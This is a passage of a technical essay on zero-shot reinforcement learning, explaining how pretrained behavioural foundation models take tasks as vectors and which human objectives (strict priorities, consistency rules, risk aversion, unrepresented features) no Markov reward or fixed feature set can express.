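# Which human objectives cannot be expressed as directions in pretrained representation spaces

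## How a pretrained agent is given a task as a vector

In reinforcement learning, an agent, meaning a program that controls a robot, a game character or some other system, learns to act by collecting numerical reward. Usually a designer writes a reward for one task and trains the agent on it, and a second task requires a second reward and more training. Since the late 2010s, researchers have been trying to build agents that first learn how their surroundings work, with no reward for any particular task. A person then supplies a task as a list of numbers, and the agent acts on it immediately. This is called zero-shot reinforcement learning. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) uses the term behavioural foundation model for an agent that trains on reward-free experience and can produce near-optimal behaviour for a large class of rewards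 that people specify later, without further learning or planning.

The task vector is a list of numbers, with one weight for each of the agent's features. A feature is a number that the agent has learned to compute from its current situation. The weighted sum of the features replaces the reward that the person had in mind. A person can therefore give the agent an objective only as a weighted sum, and whether the sum captures that objective depends partly on the features and partly on what weighted sums can express.

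### Rewards and discounted time

The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend on the present state and action alone, and not on how the agent got there. A policy, written π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A Markov reward r(s, a) is a number attached to the current state and action alone. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, in which a reward t steps ahead counts for γ to the power t:

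value of π = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

There is a second way to reach the same number, which is to add up time first and bring in the reward afterwards. The occupancy measure of a policy, d(s, a), is the discounted time that the agent can expect to spend in each state-action pair while it follows that policy. Multiplying each entry by the reward there, and adding, gives the value:

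value of π = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)

The total discounted time is always 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.9 every policy distributes ten units of time. The occupancy measure depends only on the policy and the environment, and the reward appears only in r. An agent that has learned a policy's occupancy measure can therefore evaluate that policy under a new reward without further interaction with the environment.

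### Successor features

A robot with dozens of joints has far too many states for a table with an entry for each. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding up features in place of states. Suppose that d numbers, written φ(s), describe each state, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them with weights w:

r(s) = φ(s)·w = φ₁(s)w₁ + … + φ_d(s)w_d

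(Features can describe actions too, and the argument does not change.) Put this into the definition of value:

value of π = E[ φ(s₀)·w + γ φ(s₁)·w + γ² φ(s₂)·w + … ]

The weights are the same in every term, so they come outside the expectation:

value of π = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ]·w = ψ·w

The bracket, ψ, holds the policy's successor features, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature as the agent follows the policy. Learning ψ takes some effort because it requires long-run predictions, but once learned, it can be used with one multiplication per feature.

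Barreto and colleagues point out that the assumption r = φ·w does not restrict the choice of any single reward, since that reward could itself be made a feature. The assumption becomes restrictive once the features are fixed and the rewards vary. Their examples, in which only w changes, are an animal for which food and water change in value as it grows hungry or thirsty, and a producer whose goods change in price while the production line stays much the same.

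A delivery robot with two features illustrates the identity. The first feature is 1 at the office, the second is 1 at the dock, and each is 0 everywhere else. The discount factor is 0.9, so the robot has ten units of discounted time. Under policy A, it spends six units at the office and four at the dock, which gives successor features of (6, 4). Under policy B, it spends five at the office and five in a corridor where both features are 0, which gives (5, 0).

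| Policy | Time at the office | Time at the dock | Value with weights (1, −0.5) | Value with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 5 |

Someone who wants the robot at the office and, half as strongly, wants it away from the dock picks the weights (1, −0.5), and policy B wins by 5 to 4. Someone who doesn't care about the dock picks (1, 0), and policy A wins by 6 to 5. The winner changes at a dock weight of −0.25, where both policies score 5. The robot learned nothing new between the two requests. Doubling the first set of weights to (2, −1) doubles the scores to 10 for B and 8 for A, so B still wins, because only the vector's direction affects which policy is chosen.

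The example also shows that choosing between two stored policies can't produce a third, better one. With weights (0, 1), a request to be at the dock, policy A wins by 4 to 0, although a robot that drove straight to the dock and stayed there could score far more than 4. Barreto and colleagues partly addressed this limitation with a rule they call generalised policy improvement, which scores every action under every stored policy in each state and takes the action with the highest score. They proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, allowing for errors in the scores, but it may still lack abilities that none of the stored policies has.

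### One policy for every task vector

The next step was to do away with the store. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, made the task vector, written z, an input to the learned function itself. A single network then computes ψ(s, a, z), and the policy for z takes, in each state, the action with the largest product:

π_z(s) = the action a that maximises ψ(s, a, z)·z

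This is circular because the numbers ψ(s, a, z) must describe what happens under π_z, and π_z uses those same numbers to choose its actions. When both conditions hold, π_z takes the best action according to its own values for the reward φ·z. A classical result of dynamic programming shows that any such policy is optimal for that reward.

Pretraining searches for this fixed point. The training program draws task vectors at random and takes recorded transitions from the environment. It then adjusts the network to bring ψ(s, a, z) closer to the features collected now plus γ times the predicted successor features at the next step. The random vectors serve as practice tasks, and no human task is used at this stage. By the end, the agent has, in effect, one policy for every direction in a d-dimensional space.

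All of this depends on good features, which universal successor features must get from a separate method. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) compared ten such methods, including random features, autoencoders and contrastive learning, on 13 simulated tasks. Features built from the slowest-varying patterns of movement through the environment (the eigenfunctions of its Laplacian) did well. Most of the other methods gave erratic results.

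The most consistent performer in that comparison was a different scheme, the forward-backward representation, which Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, had proposed two years earlier. It learns the features and the long-run predictions together, by factorising occupancy measures. The idea is easiest to follow in a world with finitely many states. Let M_z be the table of occupancy measures under π_z, with one row for each starting state and action and one column for each state-action pair that the agent may visit later. Values are then a matrix product, Q = M_z r. Now suppose that the table splits into two thinner ones, M_z = F_zᵀB. The forward part F_z describes where a starting point leads, and the backward part B describes how the agent comes to reach a given state. Substituting gives

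Q = F_zᵀ(B r)

The reward function r enters the calculation only through the product B r, which is a list of d numbers. If we use this list as the task vector z, the values are F_zᵀz. The policy π_z takes the best action according to these values, so it is optimal for r.

With many or continuous states, a neural network replaces each table, and a data distribution ρ weights the states. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier showed that F then contains the successor features of φ = (E[BBᵀ])⁻¹B, so both schemes use successor features and differ mainly in where φ comes from. On their benchmark, given good exploration data, forward-backward agents reached 85 per cent of the score of agents trained on the task's reward. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) describes an entropy-regularised variant, which also values randomness in the agent's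 choices.

### From a reward to a vector

Few people could write down by hand the 256 weights that a current humanoid controller takes as its task vector. What they can write is a reward, or at least a rating for a sample of states, and ordinary linear regression does the rest. The program takes a batch of states from the pretraining data, attaches the wanted reward to each, and finds the weights with the smallest average squared error:

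z_r = the z that minimises E[ (r(s) − φ(s)·z)² ] = (E[φφᵀ])⁻¹ E[φ r]

For example, a person might rate four recorded states of the delivery robot, giving 1 to each of two states at the office, −0.5 to one at the dock and 0 to one in the corridor. The matrix E[φφᵀ] then has ½ and ¼ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the vector E[φ r] is (½, −⅛). Dividing the entries of E[φ r] by the matching diagonal entries gives (1, −0.5), the weights from the table, which reproduce all four ratings exactly.

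For a forward-backward agent, z is just the average of r(s)B(s) over the sample. This is equivalent to the regression because the definition of φ above already contains the matrix inverse. To send the agent to a single goal state g, one sets z = B(g). Systems that learn their features quite differently also use the regression step, including *TD-JEPA* (2025) and the latent-prediction method in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026).

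Touati, Rapin and Ollivier restate a result from Borsa and colleagues that guarantees an optimal policy under two conditions. First, training must be exact, meaning that for every z, ψ(s, a, z) gives the true successor features of π_z, and π_z takes the maximising action. Second, the reward must lie in the feature span, meaning that some weights w satisfy r(s) = φ(s)·w in every state. The regression then returns z_r = w, and π_w is an optimal policy for r. If the reward lies outside the span, the regression returns the weights of the nearest reward inside it. The sample must also vary enough to determine the weights. If none of the four recorded states had been at the dock, any dock weight would have fitted equally well.

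Touati and Ollivier's theorem for forward-backward representations covers every bounded reward, but it requires the factorisation to be exact. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact factorisation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs in a finite world, and infinitely many in a continuous one. With the hundred or so dimensions of a practical agent, exact optimality holds for rewards in the span of B, so both schemes have the same kind of limit.

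In practice, training is also inexact. Touati and Ollivier proved that if the factorisation is off by at most ε on average, the policy falls short of the best value by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. The multiplier 3/(1 − γ) is 30 at γ = 0.9 and 300 at γ = 0.99, so small errors can matter. Zheng and colleagues note that nobody has shown the practical algorithm to converge, because the representation and the policies each depend on the other. Their version, which learns predictions for one fixed policy and then improves on it once, scored 24 per cent better on average across ten control domains. Sikchi and colleagues let four kinds of pretrained agent practise a task for a few tens of episodes while changing only z, and performance rose by 10 to 40 per cent. The agents therefore already had better policies than the ones the regression had selected. Better training and better inference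 can shrink these errors, but they can't help with an objective that has no faithful weighted sum to begin with.

### What people ask these agents to do

Most of the prominent recent demonstrations use humanoids. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained Meta Motivo, a simulated human figure, with forward-backward representations and a large set of motion-capture recordings. They then gave it 45 rewards for different kinds of movement, 50 poses to reach and many motions to copy. On the rewards, it scored 61 per cent of what separate agents achieved when each was trained from scratch on a single reward. It took about 12 seconds to go from a written reward to a finished ten-second episode. Fifty human evaluators judged Meta Motivo and the separate agents about equally successful at the reward tasks, and found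 Meta Motivo's movements more human-like in 83 per cent of cases.

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a real robot, the Unitree G1. Its rewards specify how fast and in which direction the robot should move, how high its wrists should be, or how low its pelvis should be for sitting and crouching. Because regression is linear, adding two rewards adds their vectors (before any rescaling), and combining the rewards for walking backwards and raising the arms made the robot do both at once. The vector has 256 entries and is always scaled to lie on a sphere of radius 16, which is harmless because rescaling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Repeating the regression on a different random batch of states can give a different policy, and for one of the two rewards examined closely, a few batches gave very poor policies.

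Work from the autumn of 2026 extends the range of tasks and settings. *CrossBFM* (2026) concerns a single space of task vectors for humanoids with different bodies. *I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the position of a box, and the robot's contact with it, to the features. Its robot carries, pushes and kicks boxes on request. It succeeded in 94.3 per cent of carrying trials, and in 89.3 per cent when it had fallen over on the way. *P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deliberately leaves terrain out of the features, so a reward gives the same vector on any ground. The policy uses a depth camera to adapt its movements to uneven ground.

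Engineers rarely specify a whole task with one vector. Han and colleagues split a long job such as carrying a box into phases, compute a vector for each, and switch between them according to distance, contact and progress. Wang and colleagues supply heading and speed through separate inputs because they found that with the vector alone, the robot could drift off course or step in place before an obstacle. Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Jacobian Steer*, search in simulation for a sequence of vectors that gets a robot controlled by BFM-Zero through a door with a cube in its hands, scoring each vector by its physical effect. Li and colleagues put the penalties that protect the robot's hardware, such as those for reaching a joint's limit, into pretraining, so that they shape every policy whatever vector the user later supplies.

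## What it means for a direction to express an objective

A task vector stands for a reward function, and Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7, for example, means nothing by itself. Borrowing a distinction from linguistics, they treat the reward numbers and the rule for adding them up as the syntax of a goal, and the resulting ranking of policies, or ways to behave, as its meaning. Two different rewards therefore mean the same thing if they rank all policies in the same order. For example, adding 5 to the reward in every state adds 5/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so their order stays the same. If some weighted sum of an agent's features equals 1 in every state, then adding those weights to a task vector changes its direction but not its meaning.

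Rewards are easier to add than behaviours. Abel and Ho give the example of a rat that wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece on one occasion, and the big piece and a small pink piece on another. The best route to each pair makes a detour. If the rat averages the two routes, it walks straight to the big piece and misses both small ones. It has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route. Users of BFM-Zero can combine goals by adding task vectors, but this works only if the agent has learned a good policy for the sum.

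### Three standards

Researchers have used three standards for how much of the ranking from a reward must agree with what a person wants.

The single-policy standard requires only that the wanted policy be optimal. A reward can meet this standard for any policy that is deterministic and stationary, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, describe a reward that gives +1 whenever the agent takes the action the wanted policy would take, and −1 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, conclude that the question of what rewards can express is "rather trivial" under this standard.

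Whoever uses the recipe must already know the right action in every state, which leaves little need for a reward. The recipe also penalizes all mistakes equally. Over the delivery robot's ten units of discounted time, a perfect run scores 10. A policy that departs from the wanted one for a single unit scores 9 − 1 = 8, whether the robot takes a slower corridor or drives down a flight of stairs.

Under the stricter acceptable-set standard, a person names a set of acceptable policies, and the reward must make all of them optimal and no others. Skalse and Abate give the exact condition for this. It must be possible to list one or more allowed actions for each state, so that a policy is acceptable exactly when it keeps to the lists in every state the agent reaches. If such lists exist, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal. The condition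 is also necessary, because all optimal policies share the same best long-run values. Whether an action achieves the best value in a given state therefore doesn't depend on which optimal policy the agent follows elsewhere.

"Take either lift, but never the stairs" meets the condition. "Use the same lift all day, whichever it is" does not, because both lifts would have to be on the list, and a robot could then switch between them. Skalse and Abate give two other examples that fail: "always go in the same direction" and the instruction to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. The second fails because allowing all three moves also allows playing rock every time.

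Under the full-ordering standard, the reward must rank all policies as the person would, from worst to best. Skalse and Abate adopt this standard because training seldom finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward must correctly order the imperfect policies that training might produce. Their argument applies to today's pretrained agents, which, like Meta Motivo, can perform well below specially trained ones. If the reward ranks the best policy correctly but misranks many of the others, such an agent could end up with a policy the person considers bad.

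However, a person who is sure to get the best policy doesn't need a ranking of the rest, and hardly anyone has an opinion about every pair of policies. An objective that fails the full-ordering standard may still meet the single-policy standard. The failure then matters only to the extent that the agent falls short of the best policy.

### The geometry of achievable behaviour

Whether a reward can produce a given ranking is partly a question of geometry. Write a policy's occupancy measure as a list with one number for each state-action pair. The list is a point in a space with that many dimensions. No entry can be negative, and the time must balance. For every state s′,

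Σₐ d(s′, a) = P(start in s′) + γ Σ d(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

where the second sum runs over all states s and actions a. In words, the discounted time in a state equals the chance of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from everywhere else. These are linear equations and inequalities, so the points that satisfy them form a polytope, which is a flat-sided solid like a cube or a pyramid, usually in many more dimensions. Every point of the polytope belongs to some policy. To find one, divide the time on each action by the total time in its state, and use the results as action probabilities. The corners belong to deterministic policies.

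A policy's value, Σ d(s, a) r(s, a), is a linear function of its point in the polytope. A reward therefore works like a direction, and the policy furthest along it is optimal. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, though an edge or a whole face may tie with that corner. So every reward has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic.

The smallest interesting case has one state and two actions, left and right. Let γ be 0.9. A policy that goes left with probability p spends 10p units on left and 10(1 − p) on right, so the polytope is the line segment from (10, 0) to (0, 10). With rewards r_L and r_R,

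value = 10 r_R + 10p (r_L − r_R)

The best probability p of going left is 1 if left has the higher reward and 0 if right does. Going left half the time is optimal only when the two rewards are equal, and then every other policy is optimal too, including always going left. A reward in this world can therefore express only a preference for going left as often as possible, a preference for going right as often as possible, or indifference. It cannot express the objective of going left 30 per cent of the time.

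An agent with fixed features can express even fewer objectives. A policy's successor features, ψ = Σ d(s, a) φ(s), are a linear function of its occupancy measure. This function maps the polytope of occupancy measures into a smaller space with one dimension per feature, and the task vector is a direction in that space. Policies that are far apart in the polytope may have the same successor features.

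### Three tests

This geometry gives three quick ways to show that a ranking is out of reach.

**The mixture test.** Let an agent flip a fair coin at the start and then follow policy A or policy B for good. Its expected time in each state-action pair is the average of the times under A and under B, so its value is the average of their values:

(½ d_A + ½ d_B)·r = ½ d_A·r + ½ d_B·r

The expected reward of a coin-flip between A and B is an average of their expected rewards, so it can't be higher than both or lower than both. If a person ranks the coin-flip above both or below both, no Markov reward gives that ranking, even if the coin is biased. For example, a manager who sends out a thousand delivery robots might want them to use two entrances equally. She would rather have each robot flip a coin than send them all left or all right, so no Markov reward can express her objective.

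**The equal-occupancy test.** Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value under every Markov reward, so no such reward can rank one above the other. In the world with one state and two actions, compare an agent that flips a coin once and repeats the result forever with an agent that flips again at every step. Both spend an expected five units on left and five on right. Someone who wants each robot to vary its route prefers the second agent, so no Markov reward expresses that preference. The manager of the thousand robots cares only about overall use of the entrances and has no reason to prefer either agent, so her objective passes this test, although it fails the mixture test.

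**The equal-features test.** Two policies with the same successor features have the same score ψ·z for every task vector z, so no task vector can rank one above the other. The delivery robot's policy B, which split its time between the office and the corridor, had successor features of (5, 0). Suppose that under a policy C the robot spends five units at the office and five parked across a fire exit, where both features are 0, as they are in the corridor. Policy C also has successor features of (5, 0), so no task vector ranks B above C, although a reward of −1 at the fire exit would. This test is weaker than the other two because it shows only that these features cannot express the objective, and adding a feature may be enough to express it.

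An objective can pass the tests and still not be expressible as a Markov reward. Suppose someone ranks policies by expected collisions first and uses expected deliveries only to break ties. This ranking passes because it never places a coin-flip between two policies above both of them, and it always ties policies with equal occupancy measures. The axioms below show why no Markov reward produces it.

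### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

The best-known study of these limits is by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to carry out a task and can communicate with him only through a reward. Alice may have in mind any of three kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable deterministic policies;
- a partial ordering of such policies, for example into great, good and forbidden ones, with no view about the rest;
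- a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, where a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. Alice might want Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

Abel and colleagues proved that, for each kind of task, there are examples that no Markov reward can express in some environments. In their simplest example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, which can be any direction.

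A world with two rooms and two doors is enough to see why. Suppose that the agent changes rooms at every step and can use the left or the right door each time. It starts in room 1, so its discounted time there is T₁ = 1/(1 − γ²), and in room 2 it is T₂ = γ/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9 these come to about 5.26 and 4.74. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for the left and right doors in room 1, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards in room 2. There are four deterministic policies:

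| Door in room 1 | Door in room 2 | Same door throughout? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | yes | T₁L₁ + T₂L₂ |
| right | right | yes | T₁R₁ + T₂R₂ |
| left | right | no | T₁L₁ + T₂R₂ |
| right | left | no | T₁R₁ + T₂L₂ |

The values of the two policies that keep to one door have the same sum as the values of the two that switch, because both sums contain the same four terms. If both consistent policies beat both switching ones, their sum would be larger, so this is impossible. Alice also can't make the consistent policies the only optimal ones. If each has the best value v, the switching policies' values also add up to 2v, and since neither can exceed v, both equal v and all four policies are optimal. Abel and colleagues use the reverse case, in which the agent should choose each action in exactly one of the two states, and show that changing the transition probabilities or the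 discount factor doesn't help.

Sometimes a looser requirement is enough. Suppose that Alice accepts every policy except right-right. If the three acceptable policies have equal values, the same addition shows that right-right must have that value too. But if she only needs each acceptable policy to have a higher value than right-right, she can set the reward to 1 for left and 0 for right. The values are then 10 for left-left, 5.26 for left-right, 4.74 for right-left and 0 for right-right. Abel and colleagues treat this as a separate version of the acceptable-set standard, in which the acceptable policies must all have higher values than the others but needn't tie.

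Their other type of counterexample concerns a state that the agent never reaches. Alice accepts a policy that would take action 1 there and rejects an otherwise identical policy that would take action 2. The two policies have the same occupancy measure, so her ranking fails the equal-occupancy test. This failure is less troubling because her preference concerns something that never happens.

Alice can find out whether her task is one of the impossible ones. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm of Abel and colleagues works as follows:

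1. It lists the fringe, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. It computes the occupancy measure of every policy in the acceptable set and in the fringe.
3. It treats the reward for each state-action pair as an unknown, and requires all acceptable policies to have equal values and to beat each fringe policy by at least a margin ε.
4. It solves for the rewards that make ε as large as possible. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem for which fast methods exist.
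5. If ε is positive, it returns the rewards. Otherwise it reports that no suitable reward exists.

Checking the fringe is enough because a series of single-state improvements leads from any unacceptable policy to an optimal one. If every acceptable policy beats every fringe policy, the optimal policy must be acceptable, so the series must pass through the fringe. The unacceptable policy is then no better than some fringe policy, and is therefore worse than every acceptable one. In the two-room example, the fringe is the two switching policies. Adding their constraints gives 2ε ≤ 0, so the algorithm correctly reports failure. Similar programs handle the two kinds of ordering. All of them run in polynomial time if rewards can take any value.

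To see how common impossible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions, and ran the algorithm on each set. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets. The share with a reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, which fits the example of the two doors. The looser version, which doesn't require acceptable policies to tie, succeeded more often. The experiment shows that impossible tasks also occur outside specially built examples, but the worlds were very small and the tasks random, and the researchers warn that the trends may not hold elsewhere.

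Another experiment used a familiar grid world in which the agent sometimes slips sideways and must reach a flag without falling into a fire. The usual reward is +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire. Alice accepted only two policies, both very cautious. The algorithm found a reward that expresses her task, and an agent trained on it soon matched one of these policies exactly. An agent trained on the usual reward settled slightly short of a match, because that reward makes other policies optimal.

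One could attribute these failures to a poor description of the state. If the state included the last door the agent used, a Markov reward function could reward the agent for using it again. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) supports this objection by showing that methods with memory can express this type of ordering. Abel and colleagues respond that they take the states as given. That is a fair assumption for a pretrained agent, since the person writing the task vector usually works with states and features that someone else has already fixed.

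### The axioms behind reward

The examples so far show that some objectives fail, but not what the failures have in common. Another line of work starts from the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact conditions a person's preferences must meet for this to be true.

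Bowling and colleagues begin with preferences between lotteries whose outcomes are histories of what the agent observed and did. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that four axioms are necessary and sufficient for such preferences to amount to maximising an expected utility. Here, the utility is a number u(h) for each complete history h. The reward for each step is then the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. This reward depends on the entire past, so Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to get one that depends only on the latest step.

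The idea is that putting the same step t in front of two histories A and B should shrink the gap between them by the discount factor and do nothing else:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ [u(A) − u(B)]

Here t·A means the step t followed by A. The axiom can't use utilities, since it is supposed to help establish them, so Bowling and colleagues rewrite the equation as indifference between two lotteries. One gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ) and B otherwise, and the other gives t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ) and A otherwise. When γ is 1, this means that a person with equal chances of A and B doesn't mind which of them the step t delays.

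Their theorem is that the five axioms hold if and only if utility has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

with a reward r(t) that depends only on the step. Bowling and colleagues let the discount factor γ(t) vary from step to step. The agents described earlier have a single γ, which their developers fix before pretraining, so for them the axiom must hold with that one value.

| Axiom | What it requires | An objective that breaks it |
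|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they tie | Treating justice and mercy as impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged | Preferring a coin-flip to both of its results |
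| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | Strict priorities |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before A and B multiplies the gap between them by γ | Always using the same door |

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier expressed the condition on time as three axioms, each stronger than the last. Memorylessness requires that the past never change the order of preference between two possible futures. Together with the four classical axioms, it gives a reward for each step and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. Additivity forces every multiplier to be 1, which leaves an unweighted sum of rewards. (They represent discounting as a chance that the run ends at each step.) Path-obliviousness requires that only the starting and final states matter, as in chess but not in gymnastics. Bowling and colleagues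 proved that their axiom matches additivity when γ is 1, and matches memorylessness if γ(t) may be any non-negative number.

The mixture test follows from independence. If A is at least as good as B, then by independence this ranking still holds after each is mixed half and half with A. The first mixture is just A and the second is a coin-flip between A and B, so A is at least as good as the coin-flip. The equal-occupancy test also relies on the temporal axiom, which allows a history's utility to be split into separate contributions from each visit.

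In a single environment, a ranking of policies comes from some Markov reward exactly when policies with equal occupancy measures always tie and the ranking obeys the four classical axioms for mixtures of occupancy measures. This follows from Israel Herstein and John Milnor's 1953 extension of the classical theorem to any set whose elements can be mixed, such as the polytope of occupancy measures.

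### Which objectives break which axioms

Strict priorities violate continuity but satisfy the other classical axioms. Suppose that a robot can make a delivery, stay parked or injure someone, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1,000. Attempting the delivery is then as good as staying parked when the chance of injury is 1 in 1,001. A larger penalty lowers this break-even risk but never to zero. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative. If injury is such an outcome, staying parked is better than attempting the delivery at every positive risk of injury and worse at zero risk, so there is no break-even risk. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other axioms still correspond to expected utility without continuity, but each utility is a list of numbers compared in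 order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. Skalse and Abate proved that, apart from degenerate cases, no single reward function reproduces such a ranking of policies.

Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an expected total, such as average energy use, violates both independence and continuity. Independence fails because mixing two options with a third that uses less energy can reverse their ranking, by bringing an option that exceeded the limit back within it. Continuity fails because an option exactly at the limit becomes unacceptable when one adds even a tiny chance of something that uses more energy.

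The rule about always using the same door breaks the temporal axiom because the door used first changes which of two futures is better. The preference about an unreachable state breaks none of the five axioms, but it conflicts with an assumption that Bowling and colleagues make when they move from histories to policies, that two policies with identical distributions over histories are equally good.

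People mean different things by risk aversion. Economists usually model it with a concave utility of the total, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Suppose a person values a total of G at √G, and ignore discounting. The robot can take a sure 1.5 or a fair gamble between 0 and 4. If it has earned nothing so far, the sure amount is worth √1.5 ≈ 1.22 and the gamble is worth ½·0 + ½·2 = 1, so it should take the sure amount. If it has already earned 5, the sure amount gives √6.5 ≈ 2.55 and the gamble gives ½√5 + ½√9 ≈ 2.62, so it should gamble. Every comparison uses the expectation of a number assigned to the whole history, so all four classical axioms hold. The temporal axiom fails because the robot's earlier earnings change which of the two options is better.

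One concave utility is a partial exception. If the value of a total G is 1 − e^(−αG), with α above 0, and G is an undiscounted sum, then

u(t·h) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr) u(h)

where r is the reward for step t. This is Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's form, with a payment for the step and a multiplier on the rest. The utility is therefore memoryless, although it isn't additive. With non-negative rewards the multiplier is at most 1, so even Bowling and colleagues' temporal axiom holds, with a discount factor that varies from step to step. It fails for an agent with one fixed discount factor. Skalse and Abate proved that when this factor is at least 0.5, no second reward has totals that are a curved function of the first reward's totals across all conceivable trajectories.

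Bowling and colleagues define risk aversion differently, as a penalty on the variance of the total, and attribute its failure to the temporal axiom. But a variance penalty also violates independence. If the score is the mean minus the variance, a sure 1 and a gamble with mean 1.5 and variance 0.5 both score 1. A coin-flip between them has mean 1.25 and variance 0.3125, so it scores about 0.94, but independence requires it to score 1. Bowling and colleagues suggest adding memory to the state. In their example, a reward can then make the right policy optimal, which meets the single-policy standard, but it still cannot reproduce the ranking of the other policies.

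A defender of the reward hypothesis can argue that when an objective breaks an axiom, the objective is at fault because it is incoherent. This is persuasive for transitivity, since a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has given an agent no best option to aim for. Bowling and colleagues add that psychologists' evidence of irrational choices doesn't settle whether people's goals are coherent, because a person can pursue coherent goals badly.

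The defence is much weaker for the temporal axiom, memorylessness, because the past can matter for comparing futures even when it doesn't help predict them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh argue that in a Markov world the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, so it should also contain everything relevant to comparing futures. But how a supervisor shared out the night shifts last month may have no effect on what happens next, and it can still be a good reason to choose one rota over another this month. Someone who cares about this isn't confused, and her preferences can satisfy all four classical axioms.

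The axioms cover every possible history, so an objective may violate them without the violation showing in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate describe a tree-shaped environment in which only one path leads to each state. Each state therefore records the past, and a suitable reward can reproduce any curved utility of the total. But writing that reward requires detailed knowledge of the tree, and the same reward would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Abel and colleagues proved something similar for tasks in general. A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them.

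## Rewards that the learned features cannot represent

An agent's learned features can fail to represent an objective even when it is an ordinary Markov reward. The delivery robot's two features mark only the office and the dock, so no task vector can make it avoid the fire exit. If a manager rates the office 1, the fire exit −1 and everywhere else 0, least squares returns the weights (1, 0), the same weights as for a manager who doesn't mind the robot blocking the fire exit. If the manager asks only that the robot keep away from the exit, both weights are 0. Sikchi and colleagues describe this as the extreme case, in which the projected reward contains no information about the task. An engineer who inspected the regression's residuals would notice the problem, provided that some sampled states were at the fire exit.

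Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, points out that with a task vector of finite length, some rewards are "necessarily lumped together", so the agent must use one policy for all the rewards that share a vector. Since value is linear in the reward, the best such policy is optimal for the average of those rewards. Ollivier proved that if the reward in each state is independent random noise centred on 0, this average is the weighted sum that least squares returns, which makes the usual recipe the best possible on average.

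In the robot's case, the noise assumption means that a person is as likely to want the fire exit blocked as to want it clear. These preferences cancel out, so the agent treats the exit as neutral. Real people are more likely to want it clear, so the recipe's optimality offers little reassurance here.

### Counting dimensions

A reward assigns one number to each state-action pair. If there are N pairs, rewards fill a space of N dimensions, and d features span at most d of them. Ollivier (2025) calculated in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* that, for random rewards whose squared size averages N, regressing the reward on any d independent features leaves an average squared error of N − d. On average, the features capture d/N of the reward's squared size. For a robot on a floor of 100 by 100 squares with five possible actions, N is 50,000, and 256 features capture about 0.5 per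 cent.

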